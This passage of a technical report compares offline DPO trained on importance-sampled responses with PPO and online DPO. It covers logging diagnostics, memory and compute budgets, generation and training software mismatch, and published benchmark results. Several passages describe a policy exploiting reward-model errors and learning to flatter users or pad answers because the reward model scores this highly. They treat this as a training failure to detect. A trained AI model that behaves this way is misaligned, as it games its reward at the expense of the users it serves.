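The prompt-based version did better on responses that the language model had itself generated with contrasting prompts, reaching 68.3% safe responses, against 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the version with DPO-trained models. Sampled pools also contain the model's own text, so the prompt-based weights, which take less compute, may be more useful for this method than they were in the main results.

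One can check for the problem in an ordinary run by listing the tokens whose log-probabilities changed most in a few hundred pairs. In Im and colleagues' analysis of Mistral, the most common outliers were full stops, line breaks and words such as "the". If most of the change falls on tokens like these, the model may be learning formatting differences between the responses.

### Growing length and collapsed pools

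If the reward model favors long responses, that bias enters training through the weights and labels, and the DPO loss can add to it. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so an average rise of 0.05 nats per token adds 20 nats to a 400-token response but only 10 to a 200-token one. Small per-token changes to a long preferred response can therefore quickly widen the gap between its log-ratio and that of the rejected response. When this happens, newly sampled responses grow longer during training, even on prompts that need only a short answer.

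Penalising length by default is risky. In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue results, the length penalty raised the reward-model win rate by two points but cut the GPT-4 win rate by 13. Pairs of similar length are worth trying first, since a pool of responses usually contains some.

Filtering out the preference pairs that cause displacement can make the model's responses longer. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often have a longer rejected response, because the inner products between hidden states are nearly always positive and a longer response adds more of them to the score. Removing those pairs leaves a dataset in which the preferred response tends to be longer, so they normalised the score by length before filtering.

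A pool collapses when the reference policy gives nearly the same answer every time. The effective sample size is then misleadingly high. For example, eight copies of one response have equal weights and an effective sample size of 8, although they can't form a single useful pair. Adding up the weights of identical texts before computing the effective sample size gives the correct value of 1. This check misses paraphrases, but a very narrow spread of scores can be a sign of them.

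Near-ties do more harm than exact duplicates, because a hard label gives them full weight at the start of training even when noise decided the winner. The best available evidence on such pairs is the refusal experiment, where breaking ties between two refusals at random gave much the same result as using a reward model, and training only on pairs of refusals still made refusals rarer. Soft labels or a minimum score gap limit the influence of near-ties. If most prompts produce collapsed pools, the prompts are probably too easy or the decoding temperature too low.

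### What to log

The pool measurements need only the stored scores and texts. The others require saving 10 to 20 checkpoints and generating responses from each to the same few hundred held-out prompts. The KL divergence from the reference policy should be measured on these new responses, because the training pairs would miss probability that has moved to other responses. No published threshold for the divergence is safe to copy. For example, IS-DPO settled at a square-root divergence of about 5.5, but the estimator in the paper's appendix has one ratio inverted and would overstate large values.

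| What to log | Reading | Probable meaning and first response |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean score of the pools, from the training reward model and a second one | The first rises as β shrinks, the second levels off or falls | Selection favours overrated responses; raise β |
| Effective sample size, with identical texts merged | Close to 1, with widely spread scores | One candidate dominates; raise β |
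| | Close to 1, with nearly equal scores | The pool has collapsed; drop the prompt or sample more diversely |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Still rising after the judge's win rate has peaked | Over-optimisation; return to the best checkpoint, then try a larger γ or IS-DPO |
| Log-probability of both responses | Both fall slightly with unweighted pairs | Compatible with progress towards the target policy |
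| | The preferred response falls steadily with weighted pairs, or by tens of nats with any pairs | Likelihood displacement; choose less similar pairs |
| | Most of the change falls on a few tokens, such as punctuation | The model may be learning format; inspect the pairs |
| Length of fresh responses | Rises even where a short answer is enough | Length bias; compare lengths within pairs and check the reward model |
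| Training reward against an independent judge | Reward rises, judge's win rate is flat or falls | The policy exploits reward-model errors; raise β or improve the reward model |
| | Both fall while the DPO loss improves | The DPO step is at fault; check for displacement and stop earlier |

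## Cost and stability compared with PPO

Most differences in resource use and stability arise because the offline method generates its responses once, before training, while PPO generates them throughout training. The memory and compute estimates below apply directly to DPO on importance-sampled responses. The measured times and training failures come from related methods, none of which used SNIS weights to select pairs.

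### One iteration of PPO

1. Generate. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the software stores the probability of every token.
2. Score. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. Subtract the KL penalty. The penalised reward is r(x, y) − β log(π_old(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. If a response scores 2.0 and is 5 nats more probable under π_old than under the reference policy, its penalised reward at β = 0.05 is 1.75. Implementations usually charge the penalty token by token and add the score at the last token.
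4. Estimate advantages. A value model reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. If its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when a token is added, that token has a one-step advantage of 0.4, before the penalty.
5. Update. The policy takes a few gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. The value model trains on the same responses. PPO then discards them and starts again.

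The one-step advantage of token t is δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t, where r_t is the token's own reward and V_t and V_{t+1} are the value model's predictions before and after it. This estimate is only as good as the value model, so PPO usually adds later steps with decreasing weight: A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t equals the reward actually received from token t on minus V_t, which is less biased but noisier than the one-step estimate.

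The update in step 5 maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio ρ_t is an importance weight that corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the response. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, so PPO can reuse a batch only briefly. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the generator needs the new weights after only several updates. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), for example, describes a run that generated 512 responses at a time and trained on them in batches of 128, with λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.2.

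Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops PPO's value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and uses each response's score minus the group's mean score as the advantage of every token in that response. In the eight-candidate pool, whose mean score is 0.25, the best response has an advantage of +1.75 and the worst −1.75. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO saves memory but needs several responses per prompt, and a group whose scores are all equal gives no training signal.

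### Models in memory

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO trains two of its four models, the policy and the value model, and only runs the other two. In the standard setup that *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter for a model trained with Adam in mixed precision and 2 bytes for a frozen one. For models with 7 billion parameters each, the totals are as follows.

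| Method or stage | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 140 GB |
| Offline, generating | None | Reference policy | 14 GB |
| Offline, scoring | None | Reward model | 14 GB |
| Offline, DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These figures exclude activations and the cache needed for generation, and many PPO systems also keep a second copy of the policy in separate generation software. Storing the reference log-probabilities saves only 14 of 126 GB here, less than the one-half saving Lambert gives, because the optimiser's data take up most of the memory.

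Adapters reduce the hardware PPO needs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) ran PPO on two GPUs by storing the policy and reward model in 8-bit precision and training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

The offline stages can use different hardware. Because they run one after another, a crash during DPO training doesn't lose the responses or their scores. PPO can also spread its models over several machines, but the machines have to keep exchanging responses and weights.

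### Three meanings of sample efficiency

Neither method has an advantage in how many human comparisons it needs, because both need a reward model and the same comparisons can train it for either. DPO's reputation for avoiding a reward model comes from a different procedure, which trains directly on human-labelled pairs.

In a single run, PPO probably learns more from each generated response than the offline method does, because its later responses come from an improved policy and show which mistakes remain. The offline method gets more from each response when several training runs share the same pool. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how PPO wastes responses. A model may need thousands of attempts to find a correct solution to a hard programming problem, and PPO then uses that solution for one small clipped update and throws it away.

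If samples are counted as gradient steps, the offline method usually needs fewer than PPO because it trains on a selected part of the pool and has no value model to train. This doesn't mean each step improves the policy more, so a fair comparison would count the steps each method needs to reach the same quality according to an independent judge.

### A budget of 640,000 responses

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and the reference policy writes 64 candidates for each, or 640,000 responses. Keeping 8 per prompt and pairing them, as RSO does, leaves 80,000 responses in 40,000 pairs, so DPO trains on 12.5% of what was generated. With 64 pairs per batch, one pass over the data takes 625 gradient steps.

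The same 640,000 generations would be enough for 1,250 PPO iterations of 512 responses each. With batches of 128, this would give 5,000 updates each to the policy and the value model.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token for a combined forward and backward training pass. A forward pass alone takes about two. The next table measures compute in forward passes over one response, so training on a response counts as three. It assumes that all models are the same size and that PPO goes through each batch once.

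| Operation | Offline | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Scoring | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Reference policy and value model | 80,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Training | 240,000 | 3,840,000 |
| Total | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |

For the same number of responses, PPO takes four times as many operations as DPO. The difference in running time should be smaller, because generating text token by token uses a GPU inefficiently, and both methods generate the same amount. If generation takes five times as long per operation as the rest of the work, PPO takes about twice as long overall.

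But a PPO run can use far fewer than 640,000 responses. The run in *A Long Way to Go* took 200 steps with 64 responses each, or 12,800 responses, and runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further gain. Even 200 iterations of 512 responses would use only 102,400 and take about one million operations in the table's units, less than the offline method's 1.6 million. PPO reaches the offline method's total at about 310 iterations, or at about 580 if generation is five times as slow. A single offline run with 64 candidates per prompt can therefore take more compute than a short PPO run. With 8 candidates per prompt, the offline run would take less compute because it would need only 80,000 generations.

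A second DPO run on new pairs from the same pool uses at most 0.32 million units, a fifth of the first run. Two offline runs together use 1.92 million, slightly less than two PPO runs of 200 iterations. If generation is slow, the offline method's total falls below PPO's only from the fourth run on. Most projects try several settings before they find a good one, so reusing the pool is probably the method's main saving over PPO.

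Changing the reward model requires scoring the responses again but not regenerating them. Changing the reference policy usually requires a new pool of responses, because correcting for the old policy relies on probability ratios that are unreliable for long responses. If a pool lacks some kinds of responses, every run that uses it is affected.

### Measured times and costs

Published training times for DPO and PPO are rarely directly comparable. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), DPO with LoRA took 150 and 152 minutes on two tasks, on one A40 GPU. PPO took 106 minutes on one A100 and 29 minutes on four A100s. The A100 is considerably faster than the A40, so these times don't show which algorithm needs less computation. *A Long Way to Go* reports about 32 GPU-hours for its 200 steps of PPO but has no DPO run for comparison.

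Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on how much memory and time the value model takes. They trained a value model beforehand on the data that would normally train the reward model, then froze it and optimised only the policy. They report that this cut GPU memory by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. Their policy still generated responses during training, so these figures don't include the computation that the offline method saves by not doing so.

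Cohen and colleagues measured how frequent updates to the generator affect training time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems, with some GPUs generating responses while others trained the policy. PPO sent new weights to the generators after every batch. Their own algorithm, which can learn from older responses, sent them every ten batches and had an 85% wall-clock speed-up, although PPO solved more problems on the first attempt. When half the training data came from stored solutions, their algorithm needed half as many new responses.

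That saving does not include the sampling done before training. The algorithm needs an estimate of how often the reference policy solves each problem, and Cohen and colleagues sampled 800 solutions per problem to get it. They expect generation to take drastically less compute as a laboratory accumulates stored responses over many runs, but they did not measure this.

Online training costs more when the model uses paid services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web research agent with GRPO for 50 steps. Search requests cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, for a total of roughly 17 to 25 hours. Their alternative is close to the offline method in this report, but without importance weights. They had a fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts with an LLM, and ran DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring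 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of offline training at zero. This seems to count only the training stage, because the agents that produced the data also searched the live web. Their tasks took 11 tool calls on average, so the 33,000 example trajectories for supervised fine-tuning alone would have taken about 370,000 calls. But nobody has to pay for those calls again to retrain the model or use the published data.

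### Settings and random seeds

In their survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal estimate that supervised fine-tuning has five to seven important settings and that DPO adds two to four. PPO adds the KL coefficient, the clipping threshold, the normalisation of rewards, the weight of the value loss, the generation temperature, the maximum response length and the number of passes over each batch. These settings interact. For instance, longer responses can help exploration but also make rewards more variable. Srivastava and Aggarwal call PPO especially sensitive for this reason, which is plausible, but their estimate is based on judgment rather than measurement.

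The estimate for DPO also assumes a ready-made preference dataset. Sampling the data adds settings for the number of candidates, the sampling temperature β, decoding and the pairing rule, so the offline method may have about as many settings as PPO. Most of them take less compute to tune because the runs can share a pool of candidates.

DPO training isn't reliably stable either. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, though they don't link this to online or offline training specifically. Divergence became less common when they raised Adam's epsilon, a small constant that the optimiser adds to the typical size of recent gradients before dividing by it. With a very small epsilon, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even where the gradient is close to zero and consists mostly of noise.

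Random seeds should affect PPO more than offline DPO. A different seed produces different responses, which change the policy that generates the next batch, so small differences can grow. In offline training, the seed mainly changes the order of the pairs. Repeated runs can still differ slightly because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, and *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) had to use deterministic operations to prevent this.

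Close agreement between runs on one pool doesn't show that the result would hold for another pool. Splitting 64 candidates per prompt into two sets of 32 and training on each would test this without generating more text. Error bars in papers often don't measure variation between runs or pools. The standard errors that Lanchantin and colleagues give for mathematics, for example, come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, not from training 50 models.

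Failure rates are hard to estimate from published work. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training with one or a few GPUs, complains that the published record contains the small fraction of runs that worked. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book covers GRPO and its variants on tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for PPO with a reward model.

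Some claims about stability are based on very indirect evidence. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's strong benchmark scores to suggest that larger models tolerate PPO's noisy updates without collapsing. But a finished model's scores don't show how many training runs failed or how the same model would have turned out with a different algorithm.

### Errors in the value model

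The value model has to learn while the policy it evaluates is changing. If its predictions lag behind the policy, PPO assigns the wrong advantages to tokens, and the policy moves in a poor direction before the value model can catch up. Huang and colleagues attribute PPO's instability to this kind of drift.

Value models from finished PPO runs were less accurate on held-out UltraFeedback data than value models trained beforehand. Their accuracy was 60.6% compared with 68.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 57.6% compared with 64.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both kinds were less accurate on prompts from a different dataset, and the gap between them was similar.

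This comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, its value model learns to predict the rewards of the current policy's responses, while the test data came from many other models. The results show that PPO's value models generalise less well, but not that poor predictions caused any run to fail. GRPO, which compares responses within a group, and the offline method both avoid this source of error because neither uses a value model.

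### When generation and training software disagree

Generation and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences matter more in online training than with a fixed pool of responses, because they make PPO's ratio ρ_t wrong from the start.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates this cause by building a generator whose probabilities exactly match those of the training software. The first test used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. With ordinary generation software, the model improved until about step 280, then deteriorated, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching generator, training remained stable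 and the reward reached 0.534.

The second test used GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The matching generator kept the training reward at around 0.93. With ordinary software, when the training software recomputed the π_old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to almost zero. When the generation software supplied them instead, the reward fell to about 0.4.

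The estimated KL divergence between the old and updated policies is a standard warning signal, but in the recomputed run it stayed close to its normal level for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes training collapses that often began when the generation and training software assigned very different probabilities to a few tokens, or even one. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generation software and only 0.01 in the training software, while the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001 on average. Strictly filtering the affected responses prevented these collapses.

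An exact importance weight would correct the mismatch on average, but very large weights make the gradient noisy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* calculates that, for one trained mixture-of-experts model, the exact correction raises an upper bound on the variance more than twentyfold. The paper therefore caps large weights, with a stricter cap for tokens the model was already confident about. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch depends on the model's current parameters and so changes during training, and recommends halving the learning rate at intervals.

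Most of these experiments used REINFORCE or GRPO on problems with checkable answers, not PPO with a reward model. PPO uses the same probability ratio, so the same error can affect it, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in the shorter runs common in preference training.

The offline method largely avoids problems caused by differences between the training and generation software, because DPO compares two probabilities that the same training software can compute, and errors in the response pool can't feed back into later generation. Some risk remains at deployment, since DPO adjusts the probabilities in the training software but users receive text from the generation software. Evaluations should therefore use the software that will serve the finished model.

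### Inspecting the data before training

Developers can inspect a fixed dataset before training, which they mostly can't do with PPO because it generates most of its data during training. They can read a sample of the pairs, compare the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, remove unfinished or harmful text, and search for questions from the test set. If a trained model behaves strangely, they can examine the exact pairs it learned from, remove a suspicious group, and train again.

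Reading the preference pairs isn't enough to tell where DPO will move probability. The pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have looked harmless, but training on them made the model refuse less often.

Measurements on the stored responses can be misleading even during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how varied a model's next-token choices are, and saw it fall sharply on mathematics in every training regime except offline DPO. They caution that offline training may have reduced it too, because they measured it on responses that the current model had not written. PPO generates new responses during training, so such changes can be measured without generating more. An offline run has to generate them separately, but 300 responses from each of 20 checkpoints would add less than 1% to the 640,000 generations budgeted above.

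## Final quality compared with online training

No published study seems to have compared the method with PPO directly, so all the scores in this section come from related methods. Liu and colleagues left PPO out of their main comparisons for RSO, as did Pandey and colleagues for BRAIn. Only the derivations about regenerating candidates apply to the method itself.

The offline arm of Lanchantin and colleagues' study is the closest match to this method. It samples responses from a fixed model, scores them and trains with DPO, but it uses no importance weights, and the study compares it with GRPO, the variant of PPO without a value model. Most other comparisons train DPO on existing preference pairs, which is further from the method. The TIS-DPO experiments described earlier compared importance-weighted DPO with PPO, but they weighted individual tokens in existing pairs and measured safety,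 which is only one part of quality.

### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO matches or beats PPO. One of their tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries, generated at that method's best decoding temperature, with the dataset's reference summaries. It preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time.

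Several studies disputed the claim a year later. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on dialogue and competitive programming, and PPO outperformed DPO throughout. They attribute this to a weakness described earlier, which is that DPO can raise the probability of responses absent from its training pairs.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on many preference datasets and benchmarks, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used narrow domains, ground-truth rewards or small synthetic problems. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data helped more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. If PPO's advantage is usually that small, training with DPO on a pool of sampled and scored responses could plausibly make up for it, though the study didn't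 test this.

The third study, *Understanding the Performance Gap Between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), investigates the cause. According to the summary in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), neither the coverage nor the quality of the data fully explains the online advantage, and sampling from the current policy seems to be the deciding factor. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues saved the responses from an online run, shuffled them and trained a policy offline on them. This policy still fell short of the online one, so the order in which the data arrive, matched to the state of the policy, also appears to matter.

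These studies used DPO (or a similar loss) on a static set of pairs, mostly written by other models, so their results can't separate the disadvantage of training offline from the disadvantage of using another model's text.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to that separation because the model they train also generates all its own training responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the generator received the current weights, from never (offline) to every step (online). The online runs used either DPO or GRPO.

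#### Mathematics

The training problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. A program checked each final answer, and the reward depended only on whether it was correct. For DPO, the researchers paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems on which the responses were all correct or all incorrect. The table gives accuracy on three test sets, averaged over 50 sampled answers per problem.

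| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement (44% to 56%, depending on the test set). The semi-online and online runs had nearly the same results. With 64 prompts in each batch, a generator updated every 100 steps responds to 6,400 prompts between updates, and this delay did not visibly reduce quality.

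Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500. These look like the standard deviation between single passes through the test. If they were true standard errors over 50 passes, scores on single passes would vary by about 10 points, far more than chance could produce with 500 problems. The averages therefore have less error from sampling answers than the reported figures suggest. But those figures don't include variation between training runs, so a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one method is better than another.

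The runs on mathematics also differ in their reference policy, not only in the age of the responses. Semi-online and online DPO updated the reference policy along with the generator, while offline DPO kept its original reference. With updates at every step, the policy equals its reference at the start of each step, so all the log-ratios are zero and the loss does not pull the policy towards the starting model. Online DPO could therefore drift further from that model than offline DPO, which may explain some of its extra accuracy.

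The moving reference was useful in online training on mathematics, though. When the researchers kept it fixed, responses sometimes shrank to almost nothing and accuracy fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, which probably encouraged the shortening.

#### Open-ended instructions

For requests without a checkable answer, the study used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and trained for 1,500 steps. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. All the DPO runs in this experiment kept the reference policy fixed, so the moving reference can't explain any differences.

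In both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a strong language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length. The original column headings appear to be in the wrong order, judging by another table in the study that repeats some of the numbers, so the columns below follow that table.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
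|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained between a quarter and a half of what online DPO gained, a wider gap than in mathematics. Semi-online training again did about as well as online training, except on ArenaHard with the GPT-4o judge, where updating every 10 steps scored 7 points below updating at every step. An interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use. With 32 prompts per batch, the model would have gone through the whole prompt set three times between updates.

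Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns, so offline DPO's disadvantage comes from the old responses, not the DPO loss. This is the main reason to think the study's results are relevant to PPO, which also generates responses throughout training. How PPO itself would have done remains uncertain, because a value model could help or hurt.

Some of the improvement is specific to what the judges reward. After online DPO on WildChat alone, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama from the same family, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also tended to grow longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. To limit this, the researchers chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward. They report no mathematics scores for the offline WildChat run, but its accuracy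 may have fallen less, since its scores on the other benchmarks changed less.

Training on a mix of NuminaMath and WildChat prompts with online DPO avoided the loss, reaching 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Training on the two tasks in sequence, also with online DPO, ended at 33.3% on Math500 when mathematics came first and 54.7% when WildChat came first.

#### How much of this carries over to weighted pairs

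The offline arm was strong in some respects, since it used the model's own text, a good reward model and the widest score gap each pool allowed. But it lacked soft labels and group losses, which raised offline quality by about seven points under an independent judge in Pandey and colleagues' ablation. Adding them might close part of the gap with online training.

Making better use of each pool of responses may help less in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and averaging the losses, and it made no substantial difference. But they tested this with online and semi-online training, where the next update brings new responses. An offline run has only one pool and may benefit more from using all of it.

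RSO's sampling gives a rough idea of how much selecting responses by reward can help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised win rates by 0.4 to 3.5 points over unweighted pairs, while the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval was 23 to 30 points. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, judges and opponents. But weighting would have to work far better than it has in any published test to close a gap that large.

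### Proposed causes of the gap

#### Responses missing from the pool

Weighting can't recover a response that is missing from the pool, but an online run may still find it later. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A pool of 64 responses then contains a correct solution only 6% of the time. If online training on easier problems raises the success rate on this problem to one in 50, a new pool of 64 contains a correct solution 73% of the time.

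Weighting only re-ranks the candidates, so it helps when good responses are present but rare and unweighted draws would mostly miss them.

Tsai and colleagues provide evidence that missing responses matter in practice. They studied a version of DPO that regenerates candidate responses in three rounds and adds one answer from a stronger model, GPT-4o, to each pool. Removing GPT-4o's answers was one of three changes that each lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of the model's own responses from 1 to 7 per prompt changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. A few responses that the model couldn't have written apparently helped more than several extra responses of its own.

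Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o wrote the added answers, rated the candidates and judged the final models. This weakens the evidence because language-model judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. Each result also comes from a single run. When rating models from the trained models' own families replaced GPT-4o, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral kept 82%. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o as the rater, though GPT-4o was still the judge in that test.

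An offline pool can also include another model's responses. The SNIS correction for these responses is unreliable when the texts are long, so one could leave them out of the weighting and add them to the pairs by a separate rule. Doing so doesn't change DPO's ideal optimum.

#### Rejected responses that the model no longer writes

As the policy improves, it stops making the mistakes recorded in the pool and may start making new ones. DPO can only push down responses in the pool. For example, the policy may learn to flatter the user or pad its answers because the reward model scores this highly. If the reference policy never did this, no rejected response in the pool shows the fault.

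Weighting partly corrects for this by favoring responses that the policy is more likely to write after training. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, the target policy's average reward at β = 0.5 is 2 points above the reference policy's. Only 2.3% of the reference policy's responses reach that level, or one or two in a pool of 64. Without weighting, the pairs would therefore mostly compare responses that the finished policy hardly ever writes. Weighting draws more of them from the top of the pool, where responses are closer to the finished policy's output.

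The importance-sampled responses resemble the output of the target policy, but the policy being trained doesn't move there directly. Weights fixed in advance can't account for an error that appears halfway through the run. The drift correction in IS-DAAs, covered in the section on failures, reduces the influence of pairs that the policy has moved away from but doesn't add new pairs to replace them.

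Old pairs still have some value. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, each round mixed in a shrinking share of pairs from earlier rounds, and leaving these out was another of the changes that lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Lanchantin and colleagues' result with updates every 100 steps also suggests that responses don't go stale immediately. Tang and colleagues' result with shuffled data suggests the opposite, since the dataset contained the fresh responses but the model trained on them at the wrong time. All three results are compatible if training needs a steady supply of current responses but still works when old ones are mixed in.

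#### Judging is easier than generating

Liu and colleagues argue that a model learns to compare two responses more easily than it learns to write a good one. If so, training a reward model first and using it to guide the policy helps. DPO on human pairs skips this step, because the policy has to serve as its own reward model.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on single-turn dialogues from AnthropicHH. A larger "golden" reward model labelled the data according to the Bradley-Terry formula and later judged the results. The researchers trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy, whose log-ratios also define a reward, from the same starting model on the same pairs. The separate reward model came closer than the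 DPO reward to the true preference probabilities and was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

The researchers suggest that the DPO policy is too flexible. A reward model adds one output to the network, which takes 4,096 parameters if the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 205 million parameters to turn that state into word scores. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO policy memorised them completely, but the reward model couldn't. This test supports their argument, although the parameter counts exaggerate the contrast because both models also train the shared network underneath.

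Their algorithm, DP3O, generates no new responses. It trains with DPO on the existing pairs, using a mixture of hard labels and soft labels from the separate reward model. For comparison, iterative DPO ran for three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt in a new third of the set, and the reward model selected the best and the worst. The win rates below are averages over two opponents, the base model and the dataset's preferred responses.

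| Training (Pythia-2.8B) | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 1 | 41.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 61.8% | 1.20 | – |
| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

DP3O remains almost five points behind iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. It closes half of the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in true reward. Results got worse when they took the soft labels from a DPO policy instead of the separate reward model, so softening the labels doesn't explain the benefit alone.

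Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the new responses that online training generates. A run of the offline method without importance weights would help confirm this, but the comparison doesn't include one. In that run, the starting model would answer all the prompts once, the reward model would pick the pairs, and DPO would train on them.

Round 1 of iterative DPO is a small version of this approach, since all its responses come from the starting model. It did far worse than DPO on existing pairs. The round used a third of the prompts in batches of 64, so it lasted only about 25 gradient steps, which may have been too few. However, the next two rounds were just as short and raised the win rate by 21 and 11 points.

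The method in this report already includes the remedy for this third cause, a separate reward model trained in step 2. It trains that model regardless of how the pairs are then selected, so weighting adds nothing for this cause.

### Regenerating the candidates between rounds

A compromise between offline and online training is to run the six steps, replace the generator with the trained policy, and run them again. The second round requires two decisions that the first doesn't.

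One is whether to replace the reference policy as well. If each round takes the previous policy as its reference and reaches its target exactly, then after k rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

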